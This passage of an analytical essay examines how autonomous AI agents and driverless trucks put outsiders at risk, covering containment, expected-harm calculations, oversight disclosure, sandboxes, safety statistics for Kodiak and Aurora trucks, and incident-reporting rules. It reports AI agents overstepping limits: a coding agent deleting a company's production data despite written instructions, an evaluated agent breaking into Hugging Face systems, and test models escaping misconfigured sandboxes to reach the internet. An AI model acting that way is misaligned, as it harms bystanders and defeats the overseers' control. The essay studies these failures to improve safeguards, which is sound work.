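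The last route needs no connection between the companies, because agents that run on the same model can all fail together, like drones with a common software fault. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. Independent failures would hit about ten firms a month, while a shared flaw would hit all 1,000 at once about every eight years. A hosting company can help ten firms within the hour, but if all 1,000 called at once, they and their customers would wait much longer.

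None of the incidents above involved one model failing in many firms at once. But the PocketOS case shows how a shared supplier creates a shared weakness, because Railway's immediate deletion also applied to its other customers. A shared supplier can also spread a fix. When Railway changed the rule, the change protected all its customers.

### Adding up the harm, party by party

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for the cost of such failures:

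expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × action authority × propagation

Exposure is the value at risk in the affected system. Action authority is how much the agent may change without a person's approval. Propagation is the number of steps, such as further commands or hand-offs to other agents, that follow a failure before someone catches it. This is a conceptual model, with no claim that it has been fitted to data. Its main point is that an operator can reduce the expected harm without changing the probability of failure, by narrowing the agent's authority or catching mistakes sooner.

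The formula has a single figure for exposure, and a company filling it in would naturally enter the value of its own systems. To test containment, one has to work out the loss for each party and add them up:

expected harm = probability of failure × sum over all parties of (exposure × authority × propagation)

In this invented example, a booking-software company runs an agent that updates reservations for car rental firms every hour. In any month, there is a 1% chance that the agent starts corrupting reservations. Exposure is what each group would lose in one hour if every booking were wrong. The agent can change half the bookings without approval, so its authority is 0.5. Propagation is the number of hours each group is affected. The company is affected for two hours, until it stops the agent. The rental firms are affected for three, because they work from bad records for another hour, and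 renters are affected for four.

| Party | Exposure per hour | Authority | Hours | Loss if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company (operator) | $20,000 | 0.5 | 2 | $20,000 |
| Rental firms (customers) | $40,000 | 0.5 | 3 | $60,000 |
| Renters (bystanders) | $10,000 | 0.5 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Total | | | | $100,000 |

With a 1% chance of failure, the expected harm is $1,000 a month, but a company that counted only its own losses would estimate it at $200.

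The safeguards differ in whom they help. If the company cuts the agent's authority from 0.5 to 0.1, everyone's loss falls by four-fifths, and the total expected harm drops to $200. Catching the failure sooner, so that each group is affected for one hour less, lowers the total to $650. A backup that cuts the company's own loss by 90%, but nobody else's, lowers it only to $820. The bystanders' share of the harm then rises from 20% to 24%, although no renter is worse off.

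Suppose that narrowing an agent's authority costs a company $300 a month in staff time and prevents $800 of expected harm, only $160 of which would fall on the company. The company will decline unless it expects to lose contracts over a failure or the law makes it pay for other people's losses.

Multiplying the factors can also make an agent look safer than it is. Darapaneni and colleagues ask students to compare a customer-service agent that can issue refunds up to a limit with one that can only draft them for a person to approve. Because the drafting agent has no formal authority, the multiplication gives it an expected harm of zero. But a clerk who approves 300 drafts a day will stop reading them closely, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests produce fatigue and superficial consent. A more realistic figure for authority would be the share of the agent's actions that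 go through without a proper check.

The formula also doesn't account for whether a loss can be reversed. It might give the same dollar figure to a cancelled booking and a leaked medical file, even though only the booking can be restored.

### Outsiders who have no way to object

Shi and DiFranzo looked at how much public documents show about the controls on agents. They examined 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each control, such as a record of what the agent did or a way to undo it, they judged whether the document showed it clearly, partly or not at all.

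| What the document clearly shows | Research papers (46) | Other documents (17) | All (63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 29 | 11 | 40 |
| A record of the agent's actions | 28 | 9 | 37 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| A check on the result that is independent of the agent | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge the action | 0 | 1 | 1 |

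In 30 of the 63 documents, it was clear that an agent could affect third parties, such as a colleague, a client or another company. These documents rarely described how those affected would find out or where they could complain. The only document with a clear way to challenge an action was about the design of contestable AI in general and did not describe a working agent.

In one of Shi and DiFranzo's examples, a customer asks an airline's booking agent to change a trip, and the agent follows the airline's policy and logs every step. The change could cancel the seat of a second traveller, who never gave the instruction and may have no access to the log. To get the seat back, the second traveller needs to know that an agent made the change, which booking action it was, and who at the airline can reverse it. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected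 person can quote without seeing the whole log.

Their counts need some care because they chose documents with a lot of technical detail, which makes the sample unrepresentative, and because one person did most of the classifying, with no second coder. The zero in the first column is not surprising, since a research paper that measures how well an agent completes tasks has no particular reason to describe a complaints procedure. The 17 other documents are better evidence, but they are few. Many more documents described controls partly, 38 of the 63 for recovery and 28 for ways to challenge an action. Companies may also have procedures that they don't publish, but those are not much use to a stranger who needs them.

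Before outsiders can complain, they have to find out whose agent it was. The police in Philadelphia were not looking for an agent at all. In 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. According to Chocron and colleagues, the traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the connection emerged only when the two companies' investigations came together.

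Chocron and colleagues propose a way to trace an agent. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. It then asks the company hosting the language model to search its logs for that text within a short period. A match identifies the account running the agent. The method worked almost perfectly in their tests when the operator was not trying to hide.

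The method works only if the agent's model runs on a vendor's servers and the vendor has kept its logs. The agent also has to read something that the affected party controls, so a website that receives a single form from an agent would need to have planted the text beforehand. Identifying the operator doesn't reverse the harm, although it can stop an agent that is still running and show the victim whom to ask for a remedy.

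### Can sandboxes, backups and narrow permissions restore containment?

A defender of the fourth premise can reply that all these failures came from careless set-ups. An operator can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to outside systems. It can also keep backups out of the agent's reach and give the agent access only to what the job needs. Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software, as it already had for deletions from its dashboard, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. If that rule had been in place in April, PocketOS could have undone the deletion at once, and the renters might never have known about it.

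There is some evidence that a properly built sandbox works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated search through records of recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations run inside its sandbox tools, the company found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited misconfigured sandboxes, though without compromising any outside system. Anthropic was assessing its own tools, but its findings agree with the account of the malicious package, where the configuration was also at fault.

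If so, containment depends less on the strength of the sandbox than on whether someone sets it up correctly every time. According to The Next Web, four of Anthropic's models reached the open internet during tests, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner. One contractor's mistake therefore exposed strangers to several models. Anthropic now also runs a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access during tests, blocks it and alerts a person. After the Philadelphia case, it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

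It is much less clear how many companies take such precautions. Shi and DiFranzo found clear limits on an agent's authority in 17 of their 63 documents, and a clear way to recover from its mistakes in two. Those figures measure what people write down, so actual use could be higher or lower. Companies may also leave available safeguards unused. By Railway's account, PocketOS could have had a narrower token. PocketOS's agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands, but they did not prevent the deletion. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice, and that the systems an agent connects to have to enforce the limits.

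The safeguards also work better against some harms than others. Backups can restore lost data, but they can't undo a leak or recall a message. A sandbox stops an agent from sending messages or publishing code, but a company that wants an agent to answer customers' emails has to let it send replies. Narrow permissions help in every case, even when agents at many firms share a flaw, because they limit what each failing agent can do. They also make the agent less useful, and the company that sets them bears only part of the harm if it chooses badly.

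When an agent's work has to reach outsiders, Shi and DiFranzo recommend sorting its actions by how hard they are to reverse. Reading a file may need no approval. A person should check before the agent sends a message, makes a payment or changes someone else's record, and should see exactly what will change and for whom. If nobody could repair the effect, they would require more evidence and an independent review before the agent acts. A booking agent, for example, would pause once, before the purchase or cancellation, and show the final price and every traveller affected. This keeps approvals few enough for people to read.

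The fourth premise therefore holds for fewer software agents than it first seems. It is reasonable for an agent that works on the operator's own data, has no outside connection and leaves backups that someone has tested by restoring them. Running on the company's own servers is not enough, because PocketOS's agent did that and still stranded other people's customers. An operator can check most of this before the agent starts by listing whose data it can change, whom it can contact and who will install what it produces. But an agent that passes this check easily has little contact with outsiders, so its safety record is weak evidence of how it would behave if it were allowed to write to them.

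## Freight trucks: does safety on private roads carry over to highways?

For driverless trucks, too, a safety record earned away from strangers may be weak evidence of how safe they will be among strangers. Kodiak AI first ran trucks with nobody aboard on private oilfield roads, while Aurora Innovation started on a public interstate. If the fifth premise, carry-over, is right, Kodiak's oilfield experience should make its trucks safer among strangers, and its oilfield record should help predict how safe they will be.

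### Two routes to Interstate 45

Kodiak's first run with an empty cab, in May 2024, covered 21 miles of the Permian Basin at an average of 10 mph. The company began paid driverless work for Atlas Energy Solutions that December. On its first earnings call as a public company, Kodiak AI (2025) reported 10 driverless trucks in customer operation. Atlas had 35 by the end of June 2026 and 37 by the end of September. By then the fleet had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's latest safety self-assessment.

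*Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Kodiak plans to move onto the highway next, starting with five trucks making daily runs for IKEA on the 219-mile route between Dallas and Houston.

Kodiak has hauled freight on the interstate between the two cities since 2019 with safety drivers aboard, and it has logged more than 3.5 million autonomous miles on the route, Heavy Duty Trucking reports. So the full sequence is a highway with a safety driver, then an oilfield without one, then the highway without one. If the IKEA trucks do well, the supervised highway miles will be part of the reason, but it will be hard to say how large a part.

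Aurora began driverless deliveries on the same interstate in May 2025. Within weeks PACCAR, which built the trucks, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicles contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said that the system didn't need anyone there and that the observer would not drive. The request came from a supplier with its own name on the trucks, and no regulator or other road user had asked for the change.

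The observers were still aboard in May 2026, when Aurora promised in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that its next trucks would run "without a partner-requested observer". Those trucks, built on a different manufacturer's vehicle, arrived in July, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora aimed to have 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of the year.

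| | Kodiak | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless service | Private oilfield roads, December 2024 | Interstate 45, May 2025 |
| Typical speed | Under 20 mph | Highway speed |
| Driverless record | About 58,000 paid hours to September 2026 | About 440,000 miles to June 2026, mostly with an observer in the driver's seat |
| Empty cab on a highway | Planned for the end of 2026 | For a few weeks in May 2025; new trucks meant to allow it since July 2026 |

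No federal investigation of a crash involving either company's driverless trucks appears to be public. That is somewhat reassuring, but nobody can yet compare the two companies' highway safety, because Kodiak has no driverless highway miles. If each IKEA truck makes one round trip a day, the five together will need about 200 days to match the distance Aurora had covered by June.

### What 440,000 miles can show

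Aurora reports its safety record as the number of miles its driving system, the Aurora Driver, has driven with zero "Aurora Driver-attributed collisions". The company gave the total as 370,000 miles in April 2026, and reports put it at 440,000 by June, which fits the company's earlier pace of a little over 30,000 miles a month.

"Driverless" in these figures means that the software did the driving, though observers rode in the cab for most of the miles. If they never touched the controls, as Aurora said they wouldn't, the record is as good as one from trucks with nobody aboard. Outsiders have to rely on the company's statement for this.

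"Attributed" leaves out any crash that Aurora blames on somebody else. Suppose a truck brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind runs into it. The police may well blame the car's driver for following too closely, and Aurora can truthfully report no attributed collision. Many crashes are the other driver's fault, so it's reasonable for Aurora to report the distinction. But a fair comparison with human truckers must either count all crashes on both sides or use the same rule for assigning blame on both sides. Public data are a poor check on Aurora's count. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by IIHS, an institute funded by car insurers, found federal crash reporting inadequate for monitoring a large-scale expansion.

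Taking the record at face value, how much does it prove? Suppose crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in N miles is then

e^(−rN)

To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%. Then rN = ln 20, or almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is

r = 3/N

For 440,000 miles, the upper limit on the rate of crashes Aurora causes is about 6.8 per million miles. If the true rate were higher, Aurora would have had at least a 95% chance of causing a crash by now.

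Large trucks in the United States drive about 330 billion miles a year and are in roughly half a million police-reported crashes, or about 1.5 per million miles, regardless of fault. If truckers cause half of those crashes, or 0.75 per million miles, an ordinary fleet with human drivers would have about a 72% chance of driving 440,000 miles without causing one. Aurora's clean record is therefore what we would expect from average truckers. From that record, we can rule out a system about nine times as dangerous as human truckers, but we can't tell whether Aurora's is twice as safe or twice as dangerous.

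For deaths, the distances become enormous. Kodiak AI cites a US Department of Transportation estimate that 5,472 people died in crashes involving heavy trucks in 2023. Divided by 330 billion miles, this is about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. Some crashes kill more than one person, so the rate of fatal crashes is a little lower, at roughly 1.5 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, a company would need

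3 ÷ (1.5 per 100 million miles) = 200 million miles

without a fatal crash. Aurora had driven about 0.2% of that by June.

A fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year, would take almost seven years to cover the distance. Kodiak hopes to have 5,000 trucks by the end of 2029, and a fleet that size would take about three months. Thousands of the trucks will therefore already be on the road by the time such proof exists.

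A good system might also fail the test by bad luck. If a company's trucks have half the human rate of fatal crashes, the company can expect 1.5 fatal crashes in 200 million miles and has only a 22% chance of seeing none. After one fatal crash, the limit rises from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the company needs about 316 million miles to support the same claim.

The national average is too lenient a standard for Interstate 45 because it includes city delivery trucks and rural roads with no barrier between opposing lanes. Interstates are safer per mile than most roads. If the fair standard for an interstate is half the national rate, the distance needed doubles to 400 million miles.

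The formula also assumes that the system being tested stays the same. Aurora changed both its sensors and its truck model in July 2026, so strictly speaking, the mile count for the new trucks starts at zero. Even on the same road, counting the earlier miles requires an argument that safety carries over from the old trucks to the new ones.

### What an oilfield can teach

The same arithmetic applies to Kodiak's oilfield work, but the right unit of exposure depends on the fault. Some faults become more likely with every hour the truck is switched on, some with every mile, and some only when another vehicle makes an awkward maneuver. The table below assumes an average speed of 15 mph. Its limits hold only for faults that have never occurred in the oilfield, and only Kodiak knows which those are.

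| Possible failure | Depends on | Oilfield exposure | 95% upper limit if it has never happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main computer shuts down | Hours | 58,000 hours | 1 in about 19,000 hours |
| A steering part wears through | Miles | 870,000 miles | 3.4 per million miles |
| The software misjudges a car merging at 65 mph | Merges | None | No limit |

The oilfield is a good place to learn about the first kind of failure. At 60 mph, Aurora's 440,000 miles would take about 7,300 hours, and Kodiak's trucks have worked about eight times that long without a driver. They may have spent some of those paid hours loading or waiting, but a computer can fail while the truck is parked. A washboard dirt road also probably shakes cables loose sooner than smooth asphalt. Kodiak's mechanics learn which parts to replace and how often, and that knowledge should carry over to highway trucks that use the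 same parts.

Evidence of safe braking on private roads carries over only partly to highways. The software sends the same kind of command to the same kind of brakes, so oilfield driving may reveal a sticking valve. But a loaded truck braking at 4 m/s² needs about 10 metres to stop from 20 mph and about 105 metres from 65 mph, not counting reaction time. The brakes also have to absorb more than ten times as much energy when stopping from the higher speed. Thousands of gentle stops on a lease road show that the brakes respond, but hardly test their limits.

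Long-range sensing is tested even less on private roads. Aurora's newest laser sensor has a range of one kilometre, which the company says gives the truck more than 34 seconds to react at highway speed. At 20 mph, a truck has about the same time to react to an object 300 metres away. A system that was unreliable beyond 300 metres could therefore haul sand for years without the weakness causing a problem.

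Both companies also have people who help the trucks remotely. Aurora has discussed its remote assistance publicly since 2019 and has answered a senator's questions about it. In its review of 2025, Kodiak AI said a software update had reduced how often its trucks needed remote help. Staff who learn to watch several trucks at once and decide when one needs attention can use the same skills on the highway, but not every remedy will carry over. Kodiak announced in 2025 that remote staff could steer its trucks at low speed, using technology from the German company Vay. A half-second delay in the video link matters little at 5 mph, because the truck moves only about a metre in that time, but at 65 mph it moves about 15 metres.

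Some driving behavior that is safe in an oilfield is dangerous on an interstate. On a quiet lease road, a truck that can't reliably identify what its sensors detect can simply stop, losing some time and perhaps annoying a driver behind it. Stopping in a lane of Interstate 45 may cause a crash, so the truck has to find a shoulder, judge the gaps in traffic and move across, possibly while still affected by the fault that made it need to stop. Oilfield driving gives it little practice at this and may even reinforce stopping in the lane.

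Other drivers also behave differently on highways. Most drivers on a lease road work in the oilfield and see the trucks every day, while nearly everyone on the interstate is encountering one for the first time. But familiarity can also lead drivers to take risks. At an Australian mine, a driver cut in front of a haul truck, probably counting on it to stop. Highway drivers could start doing the same once they learn that the trucks always brake.

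These differences limit how much oilfield driving can improve highway safety. A hypothetical system might have 10 serious failures per million highway miles, four from machine faults and six from misreading traffic. If oilfield work lets the company prevent three of the four machine failures, seven failures remain. Preventing all four would still leave the six traffic failures, which are the most likely to hurt a stranger.

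Removing machine faults early is still valuable. In April 2022, a truck run by a rival developer, TuSimple, swerved left on Interstate 10 in Arizona and hit a concrete barrier. Its software had carried out a left-turn command that was about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed the people in the cab for failing to restart the system properly, and federal regulators opened an investigation. The fault could have occurred without highway traffic. On a private road in the Permian Basin, it would probably have put a truck in a ditch, and the company could have fixed it before its trucks drove alongside other people. This is the strongest argument for starting on private roads, but it depends on the company investigating a truck in a ditch as seriously as it would a highway crash.

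### Kodiak's readiness measure

Since a company can't drive 200 million miles before it launches, it needs another way to argue that its trucks are safe. It usually makes a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The case makes a broad claim, for example that the truck can run between Dallas and Houston without unreasonable risk, and supports it with narrower claims, such as that the truck can stop safely if its main steering fails. Each narrower claim needs evidence, which might come from a calculation, a simulation, or tests on a closed track or the road.

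Kodiak's Autonomy Readiness Measure turns progress on the safety case into a percentage. Kodiak AI (2026) defines it as the share of claims and evidence that are "materially complete". For long-haul driving, the company has reported these figures:

| Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 84% | 86% | 91% | 93% | 99% |

Kodiak uses a single AI architecture in all its trucks but keeps a separate safety case for each operating environment. In November 2025, after almost a year of running trucks with nobody aboard, it put its safety case for industrial work at 100% complete and its long-haul case at 78%. These figures are useful evidence about how far safety carries over to highways, and they come from the company with the most reason to exaggerate the carry-over.

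Much of the other 78% may have come from the millions of supervised miles on the interstate rather than from the oilfield. Kodiak says that the long-haul case "builds on" the industrial one, but when it announced the 93%, it didn't say what share of the long-haul claims rest on oilfield evidence. That would be the most informative figure.

The measure shows that the company has written down the conditions it must meet before removing the driver, and that the list of unfinished items is getting shorter. That is better than a launch date alone. CFi.CN reports that Kodiak will start the highway service only once the whole case is complete.

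But a truck can be unsafe even when its safety case is 99% complete. If a safety case has 100 claims and the only unfinished one is that the backup brakes work, the measure is at 99% and the truck should stay in the yard. Kodiak's situation was uncomfortably close to this example. According to Wallace, when Kodiak announced the 99% in November, the remaining work included verifying the primary and backup controls, along with safety assessments, checks on the simulator and documentation.

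Equal steps in the percentage also don't represent equal amounts of work. The measure rose nine points in the six months to August and another six in the next two months. Several long tests may have finished together, or the late items may have been easy. Outsiders can't tell, because Kodiak decides which claims belong on the list and when each one is materially complete.

A claim missing from a safety case is harder to spot than an unfinished one. The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A safety case for that car could have reached 100% completion and still left them out. Driving in an oilfield is unlikely to reveal missing claims about pedestrians and merging cars, because there are so few of either.

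Aurora's history is another reason not to use the percentage to predict a launch date. Aurora published a readiness measure under the same name before its own launch, and in late 2024 it still had to postpone that launch from the end of the year to April 2025, which was the right decision if the work wasn't done.

In October 2025, Nauto, an outside company that assesses the driving of commercial fleets, gave Kodiak 98 out of 100, tied for the highest score it had recorded. This is good evidence that Kodiak's trucks drive smoothly and carefully on an ordinary day. But because the score is for comparing fleets that mostly have human drivers, it is unlikely to test what happens when the steering computer fails with nobody aboard.

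### California's three permits

California now orders deployment by whether a driver is in the cab. It used to ban autonomous trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its public roads. Under its new rules, a company must test with a trained driver in the seat, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial driverless service. Each step requires a separate permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV's April 2025 draft required heavy-truck companies to complete 500,000 test miles at each stage of testing before moving on.

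By the 3/N rule, 500,000 miles without a given type of crash puts the upper limit on its rate at 6 per million miles. That could reveal a system far worse than a human driver, but the distance is 400 times too short to draw any useful conclusion about deaths. It may be more useful for making a company test its trucks in the traffic, weather and roadworks of the place where it wants to operate.

A driver in the seat also protects bystanders during the first stage, though Herzberg's death shows how unreliable that protection can be. Supervised miles expose the software to fast traffic while a person can still correct it, and oilfield miles show whether a truck can manage with nobody aboard. Kodiak is one of the few companies that have done a great deal of both. Neither tests a truck in fast traffic with nobody aboard, so the first driverless weeks on Interstate 45 will still be an experiment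 that puts other drivers at risk.

Aurora and Kodiak received the first California permits in August 2026. Kodiak's permit is for testing with a driver, the first of the three steps (Kodiak AI, 2026). In the same quarter, Kodiak began hauling freight between Fresno and Los Angeles with the carrier DTL Transport.

The rules may not survive, because the Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sued to have them repealed days before the permits came out (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The union had earlier backed two bills that would have required a trained person in every heavy autonomous truck in the state, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Because the union has its members' jobs to protect, its safety arguments need checking, but they shouldn't be dismissed for that reason.

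Winning the lawsuit would not necessarily make people on the road safer. If a court struck down the rules and the old ban returned, Californians would face no risk from these trucks, but companies would test in states with looser requirements. Texas, where both companies run their main routes, now requires authorisation for driverless commercial vehicles, but a company gets it largely by certifying that it meets the conditions and doesn't have to complete a fixed distance at each stage.

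The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard and override conflicting state laws. A single national rule has advantages for freight, since a truck that needs a driver at the Arizona border saves much less money. But if the bill removed California's steps without a similar replacement, each company would set its own order of deployment and decide what counts as enough evidence.

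### Safety or early revenue?

Kodiak's history suggests that business shaped the order of its deployments at least as much as safety did. FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics details safety profile of self-driving technology* covered the company's first safety report in 2020, which explained why it was concentrating on "structured highway driving". Kodiak moved into the oilfield later, when Atlas offered private roads and a steady load of sand and was willing to buy the trucks. Don Burnette, Kodiak's founder, may believe both that the oilfield is a safer proving ground and that it pays sooner, and we can't tell from public documents how much each motive mattered.

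Kodiak's revenue so far is modest. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $3 million, including a one-time $500,000 from defence work, and had an operating loss of $50.4 million. The oilfield has probably been worth less as a source of early revenue than as a way to show investors and freight companies that the trucks can run without a driver. Kodiak's chief financial officer, Surajit Datta, expects a significant majority of its trucks to carry long-haul freight eventually.

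A quiet private road exposes few strangers to harm, whether the company chose to run its sand trucks there out of caution or for the contract. A policy that works only when companies act out of concern for strangers would not be much use. In this case, the cheaper place to start was also the safer one, which counts in favour of operator-first ordering.

Kodiak's motive matters when its need for money conflicts with caution, and it is close to that point. It ended September with $114 million in cash and marketable securities and expected to use $42 million to $44 million in the following quarter. At that rate, the money would last about eight months. Kodiak can raise more, and launching driverless trucks on highways on schedule would make that easier. Kodiak also decides when its own safety case is complete. There is no evidence that it has cut corners, but people who share the interstate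 with its trucks have to trust it to delay the launch if necessary, even when it is short of money.

Aurora is under less immediate pressure, with almost $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). It has a different problem with incentives. Aurora now runs and insures the trucks, so the company that wrote the software also pays when it fails. From 2027 it plans to move customers gradually to a subscription, under which they buy and manage the trucks. Kodiak already works this way with Atlas, and has agreed to equip 75 long-haul trucks that DTL will own and run. A haulage firm will then operate the trucks on public highways, knowing much less than the developer about how the system fails.

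Before the first IKEA truck leaves without an observer, Kodiak could remove some of the doubt by using its oilfield records to predict how often the highway trucks will have a computer fault, need remote help or pull over. It could also state what results would lead it to put the observer back in the cab. An assessor whose fee didn't depend on the launch could then compare the predictions with what happens in the first 100,000 miles. If safety carries over as the engineering suggests, the predictions should be close for hardware but poor for traffic. So far, Kodiak and its customer own the records needed for this test, and the records come from roads that the public doesn't use.

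## Places the public does not see: hidden harm or earned trust?

Kodiak's trucks could build up a good or bad record in the oilfield for years without anyone in Dallas hearing about it. The sixth premise of operator-first ordering is that outsiders learn what happens in the first settings, and that public trust rises or falls with the record. Mines, lease roads and company servers are low-visibility domains, meaning settings whose failures outsiders rarely see. Whether companies earn trust there or fail in private depends first on what they must report.

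### What operators must report

| Setting | What the law requires a report of | To whom, and how soon | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines, Western Australia | Deaths, injuries, loss of control of a vehicle, anything that could have caused serious harm | WorkSafe; immediately for the gravest events, as soon as practicable for the rest | Summaries of selected incidents |
| Mines, US | Deaths, life-threatening injuries and ten other listed events; lesser injuries and illnesses | Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA); 15 minutes for listed events, ten working days for the injury form | Searchable accident data and regular statistics |
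| Public roads, US | Crashes while driving software is on, above a low threshold | NHTSA; five days if serious, otherwise the middle of the next month | Monthly crash data, partly redacted |
| Private oilfield roads, US | Workers' deaths and severe injuries | Workplace safety agency (OSHA); 8 hours for a death, 24 for a hospital stay, amputation or lost eye | Severe-injury data |
| Drones, US | Deaths, serious injuries, some damage and malfunctions | NTSB at once; for small drones under the basic rules, also the FAA within ten days | NTSB investigations |
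| Most capable AI models, EU | Serious incidents | EU AI Office, "without undue delay" | No routine publication |
| Most capable AI models, California | "Critical safety incidents" | State emergency office; 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |

Western Australia's mines have the broadest reporting duty. Under WorkSafe Western Australia's *Incident notification* (2023), a mine must report a vehicle that starts or moves when it shouldn't, or fails to stop when it should, even if nobody was near it. The regulator should therefore hear about unexpected restarts like the one that nearly hurt two operators in 2019. After the worst events, the mine must also leave the site untouched until an inspector arrives or gives other directions.

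The public hears about far fewer incidents than mines record. The regulator publishes summaries of incidents that hold a lesson for other mines. A typical edition, WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary April 2026 edition* (2026), covers a fine for an employer whose apprentice was paralysed, a falling drill boom, flying metal shards and a review of lighting towers. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found only 53 published summaries involving autonomous haul trucks in more than 11 years, whereas Pascoe and colleagues found 432 driverless-truck incidents in one mine's own database in five years. Most of the 432 were probably too minor to publish, so the gap needn't mean that anyone concealed them. But an outsider couldn't tell from the summaries how often the trucks went wrong.

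The New South Wales Resources Regulator publishes the number of notifications it receives from mines, which was 501 in the last three months of 2025 (*Quarterly safety report*, 2026). It classed 324 of them as dangerous, potentially dangerous or "high potential" incidents, which it lists separately from deaths and injuries. But the report doesn't separate driverless trucks from other machines.

American mines have 15 minutes to report a death but no general duty to report a near miss. Two driverless trucks could collide and, if nobody was hurt and nothing burned, the crash would appear nowhere on the list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Investigation, Reports and Records of Accidents, Injuries, Illnesses, Employment* (1977). The list does include any event at a mine that injures someone outside it. Anyone can look up accident reports in MSHA's data system, and the agency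 turns the injury figures into a rate:

injury rate = cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent 100 people working full time for a year. Having hours to divide by is a strength, but they are employees' hours, which automation reduces. When the truck drivers leave the pit, the injury rate can rise because injuries are divided by fewer hours, even if nobody's job has become more dangerous.

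NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires named companies (106 in May 2026) to report crashes on US public roads. A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. If the vehicle was driving itself, the same deadline applies to a crash that leads to a tow-away. Companies report lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles monthly if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone. An allegation is enough to trigger the duty to report, and a company that fails to report risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day.

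NHTSA's crash-reporting order usually doesn't cover a stationary car scraped by another vehicle, and it never covers near misses. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the agency turned down requests to add near misses and total mileage because both would make more work for the companies. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not as a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Without mileage, nobody can tell from the crash data whether a company with 40 crashes is safer than one with ten.

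OOIDA, a truckers' association, complained that "mostly voluntary" federal reporting leaves the public uninformed about autonomous vehicles (Land Line, *Driverless trucks surpass 100,000 miles in Texas*, 2025). It was right about mileage, near misses and calls for remote help, which companies disclose when it suits them, but wrong about crashes, which they have had to report since 2021.

Bystanders reveal some failures that companies don't have to report. If a driverless taxi blocks a fire engine without touching it, its owner has no crash to report under the order, but the firefighters notice and have no reason to keep quiet. In July 2026 NHTSA's head said that driverless cars showed a "clear pattern" of interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

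NHTSA's order covers only publicly accessible roads, and private roads also lack the firefighters. The mining rules cover a mine's private roads, but they don't count an ordinary oil well as a mine, because the mineral is liquid and nobody works underground. That leaves OSHA, which has to be told only when a worker dies or is severely injured. If one of the sand trucks slides into a ditch on the way to a well without hurting anyone, or misses a pickup by a metre, no federal safety agency has to be told.

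Reporting duties are narrowest for software. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. These include deaths, grave harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. Developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, have a separate duty to report within 15 days, but the EU has moved to postpone the main rules for those systems to December 2027 or later. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The "critical safety incidents" it defines involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control.

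The deletion at PocketOS, which left car rental firms without their bookings, would probably fall below both thresholds. European privacy law covers some incidents below them, because it requires a company to tell the authorities within 72 hours about a leak or loss of personal data that could put people at risk. An operator generally doesn't have to report an incident in which its agent only wastes a stranger's time or corrupts records that someone then repairs.

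### Why a low count can mean a more dangerous place

Even where a duty to report exists, the number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and on how many of them somebody writes down. In this invented example, two mines run the same number of hours:

| | Mine A | Mine B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per million hours | 10 | 30 |
| Share of events reported | 20% | 90% |
| Actual events per million hours | 50 | About 33 |

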